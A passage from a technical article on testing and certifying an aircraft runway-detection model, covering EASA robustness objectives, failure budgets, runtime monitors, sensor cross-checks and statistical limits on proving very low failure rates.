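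At one airport, the combination might occur on 1 in 500 approaches. A failure rate of 0.0024 would then produce 4.8 failures per million approaches there, 48 times the budget. The fleet average also changes if airlines add flights to that airport. Developers therefore need to recheck the frequencies after the system enters service, even if the detector has not changed.

### What EASA requires for robustness

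Several of EASA's objectives affect how a developer tests edge and corner cases. The table summarises these objectives and their anticipated means of compliance, EASA's term for ways an applicant might meet an objective. The LM objectives apply to the trained model, and the IMP objectives apply to the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Anticipated means of compliance |
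|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithms | Manage the effects of changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, noise or wrong labels |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the whole ODD | Test disturbances such as sensor noise in nominal cases, singular points, edge cases and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test singular points and edge or corner cases inside the ODD, such as snow or fog, along with out-of-distribution and adversarial cases |
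| IMP-09 | Verify the converted model's stability | Test the same kinds of case as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Verify the converted model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test edge or corner cases inside the ODD and out-of-distribution cases |
| LM-16 and IMP-12 | Confirm that verification is complete | Evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" |

A detector can be stable without being robust. For example, a detector that misses every runway in heavy snow is stable if adding a little noise doesn't change its output.

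EASA does not set a pass mark for edge or corner cases. The applicant defines and documents acceptable levels for the robustness and stability measures. The disturbances used to test stability should represent the ODD. The measured performance on the test data then goes into the safety assessment. The regional failure budget is one way to derive a pass mark, but the objectives do not require it.

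The phrase about pairs could mean either the runway detector's 45 pairs of parameters, all of which a single image technically covers, or the 1,125 pairs of values. The second reading is more useful, and the applicant should agree on it with the agency before collecting data.

For LM-13, EASA suggests that formal methods could help find adversarial images, which the developer can then add to the training data. EASA also warns in the concept paper that returning to training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new one. A new test set is hard to collect when the cases are rare. If a detector fails on the last of 1,250 approaches and the developer uses those recordings to correct it, testing the new version may take another 1,250.

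NPA 2025-07 mainly changes the legal basis. EASA wrote it in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which sets the requirements for high-risk systems, including one on accuracy and robustness. The proposal is also meant to allow AI to be used in more aviation domains later. EASA's public summary does not show whether the objectives in the table or the expectations for synthetic test data will change.

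### What to do when the evidence falls short

If a developer cannot collect 1,250 approaches, other parts of the system can reduce the risk. Kaakai and colleagues link examples of possible protections to their data categories. The following table condenses these examples and applies them to the runway detector.

| Data category | Possible effect | Protection in flight | Example for the runway detector |
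|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Weak performance on known inputs or in part of the ODD | Detect the weak region and switch to another function | Withhold the output at an airport where tests found large errors |
| Edge case or feasible corner case | Model malfunction | Watch for extreme values and switch when necessary | Warn the crew as visibility approaches 2 km |
| Outlier | Model malfunction | Filter the input before it reaches the model | Withhold the output when visibility is below 2 km |
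| Inlier | Incorrect output | Compare inputs from dissimilar sources | Compare the reported visibility with the haze in the image |
| Novelty | Incorrect output or malfunction | Check the range of the output and switch when necessary | Reject a runway position far from the approach path |

#### Narrowing the ODD

If the detector performs poorly in a condition, excluding that condition from the ODD removes the need to show good performance in it. Excluding the combination of low sun, standing water and a steep approach would affect only 1 approach in 24,000. But the aircraft will still encounter the combination, so the system has to recognise it and withhold the detector's output.

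The system can calculate the sun's position and measure the approach angle, but it may have no current information about water on the runway. The designers would then have to exclude every steep approach into a low sun. That is 1 approach in 800, 30 times as many as they would exclude if the system could check for water.

#### Cross-checking with another sensor

A second source of position, such as satellite navigation, can reveal an error in the camera's result. Suppose the detector fails on 1 in 100 approaches in the combination, and the other source misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. The chance of an undetected failure on any approach is then

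1/24,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 ≈ 4 in 10 billion

This result depends on how well the second source works when the camera fails. An infrared camera looks through the same rain as an ordinary one, so two sensors that each perform well on average can still provide little protection in bad weather. If the second source misses 5 per cent of the detector's failures because of a shared cause, the chance rises to about 2 in 100 million, 50 times as high.

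#### Handing over or going around

The system can also return control to the pilot, or the aircraft can go around (abandon the approach and climb away). The time available depends on when the system detects the problem. At 60 metres per second, an aircraft 6,000 metres from the threshold reaches it in 100 seconds, while one 280 metres away reaches it in less than 5. In the second case, a monitor that waits for two seconds of missing detections would use nearly half the available time.

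False alarms are also a burden, because a monitor that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of approaches would cause 10,000 unnecessary go-arounds a year in a fleet making a million landings. The right response to a failure depends on the task. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but if a collision detector fails in flight, a person or another system must still watch the sky.

### How well runtime monitors work

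Dario and colleagues tested three runtime monitors, which check a model while it operates, on a small runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The monitors worked in sequence:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the permitted ranges. It had no information about weather.
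- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. It rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training data.
- The model monitor compared numbers from near the detector's output with those recorded for correct detections in training.

The researchers counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. A box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. The first three columns of results show percentages of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

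| Monitors used | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Share of accepted images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors nearly halved the share of images with an accepted error, from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent. But they rejected 39 per cent of the images on which the detector was correct. When the system provided an output, it was wrong 17.7 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than without monitors. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two did not improve this figure.

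Some of these rejections are correct. The test set included images from aircraft outside the permitted ranges, which the ODD monitor should reject even if the detector finds the runway. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

They also added fog, brightness changes, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. At the strongest noise level, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, which removed all the errors but left no output. The monitor also rejects unfamiliar images that the detector can handle. In medium fog, the detector was wrong on 26.1 per cent of images, only moderately more than without fog, but the monitor rejected 78.6 per cent.

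Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such conditions because they are rare, although fog is not rare at every airport.

The monitors were less consistent with blur. At the medium level of frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught errors on only 6 per cent of images, leaving 32.7 per cent wrong but accepted. All these results come from single synthetic images, so they do not show how often the monitors would interrupt a real approach.

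#### Why novelty is difficult to detect

A monitor misses a condition that changes nothing it measures, as with the warm air in the take-off example. A closed runway marked with an X may be such a case for a camera system. The aircraft is in a permitted position, so the ODD monitor accepts the image. A distant X barely changes the image's overall brightness or number of edges, so the out-of-distribution monitor probably accepts it too. The closed runway still looks like a runway, so the detector's internal numbers may resemble those of a correct detection.

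Satellite navigation would not help either, because the runway is where the database places it. A notice to pilots that the runway is closed would reveal the problem, but only if the designers had thought to feed such notices into the system.

### Whether testing can demonstrate very low failure rates

Sceptics argue that the required number of test approaches is too large to achieve. Ordinary approaches make up almost all traffic, and showing that the detector fails on no more than 1 in 10 million of them would require about 30 million independent approaches without a failure. A limit of 1 in a billion would require 3 billion. Any significant change to the detector could also mean repeating the tests. Rendering can produce enough images, but not the evidence that each result matches reality.

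Statistical learning theory offers another route by limiting how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. One formula that EASA gives as an example is

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong, and d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With d at 1 million, n at 10 million and δ at 5 per cent, the formula guarantees only that the error rate on new data is less than 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing that limit to 0.24 points, the failure rate permitted in the earlier combination, would take about 2.7 trillion training images.

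EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large, though it does not rule out better limits in future. Meanwhile, applicants can use limits based on test results. These do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set, such as the 30 million approaches discussed above.

The usual reply is that the whole system has to meet the target, not the model alone. For example, suppose the detector fails on 1 in 1,000 approaches, a monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures, and a cross-check misses 1 in 100 of the remainder:

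1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Each of these rates looks testable. Showing the first takes 3,000 approaches without a failure, and showing each of the others takes 300 detector failures that the protection catches.

But the second and third rates apply only when the earlier parts have already failed. At 1 failure per 1,000 approaches, collecting 300 detector failures would take about 300,000 approaches. Testing the cross-check requires 300 cases in which both the detector and the monitor have failed. These occur once in 100,000 approaches, so collecting them would take 30 million approaches, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. The saving comes from arguing that the parts fail independently, or from causing failures deliberately.

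Both shortcuts can mislead. Shared causes such as heavy rain make failures less independent, and monitors may catch deliberately induced failures more easily than natural ones. In the study by Dario and colleagues, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error under the strongest noise but only about 20 per cent of the errors on the original test images. All three monitors together missed 52 per cent of the errors on the original images, far more than the 1 in 100 in the example.

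Supporters of the system-level approach can also point to conventional aircraft software. Engineers rely on requirements, reviews and a development process whose rigour depends on the consequences of failure, rather than on tests demonstrating that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. EASA extends this reliance on process to machine learning with its objectives for data, training and verification. The comparison is limited because a reviewer cannot trace a network's individual weights to requirements.

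The system-level reply is the more convincing of the two, provided there is evidence for the independence argument. Rare-case tests can supply some of that evidence if developers test the protections together with the detector. For instance, they can record the outputs of the detector, the monitor and the second sensor during planned approaches in heavy rain, and count how often all three fail on the same approach.
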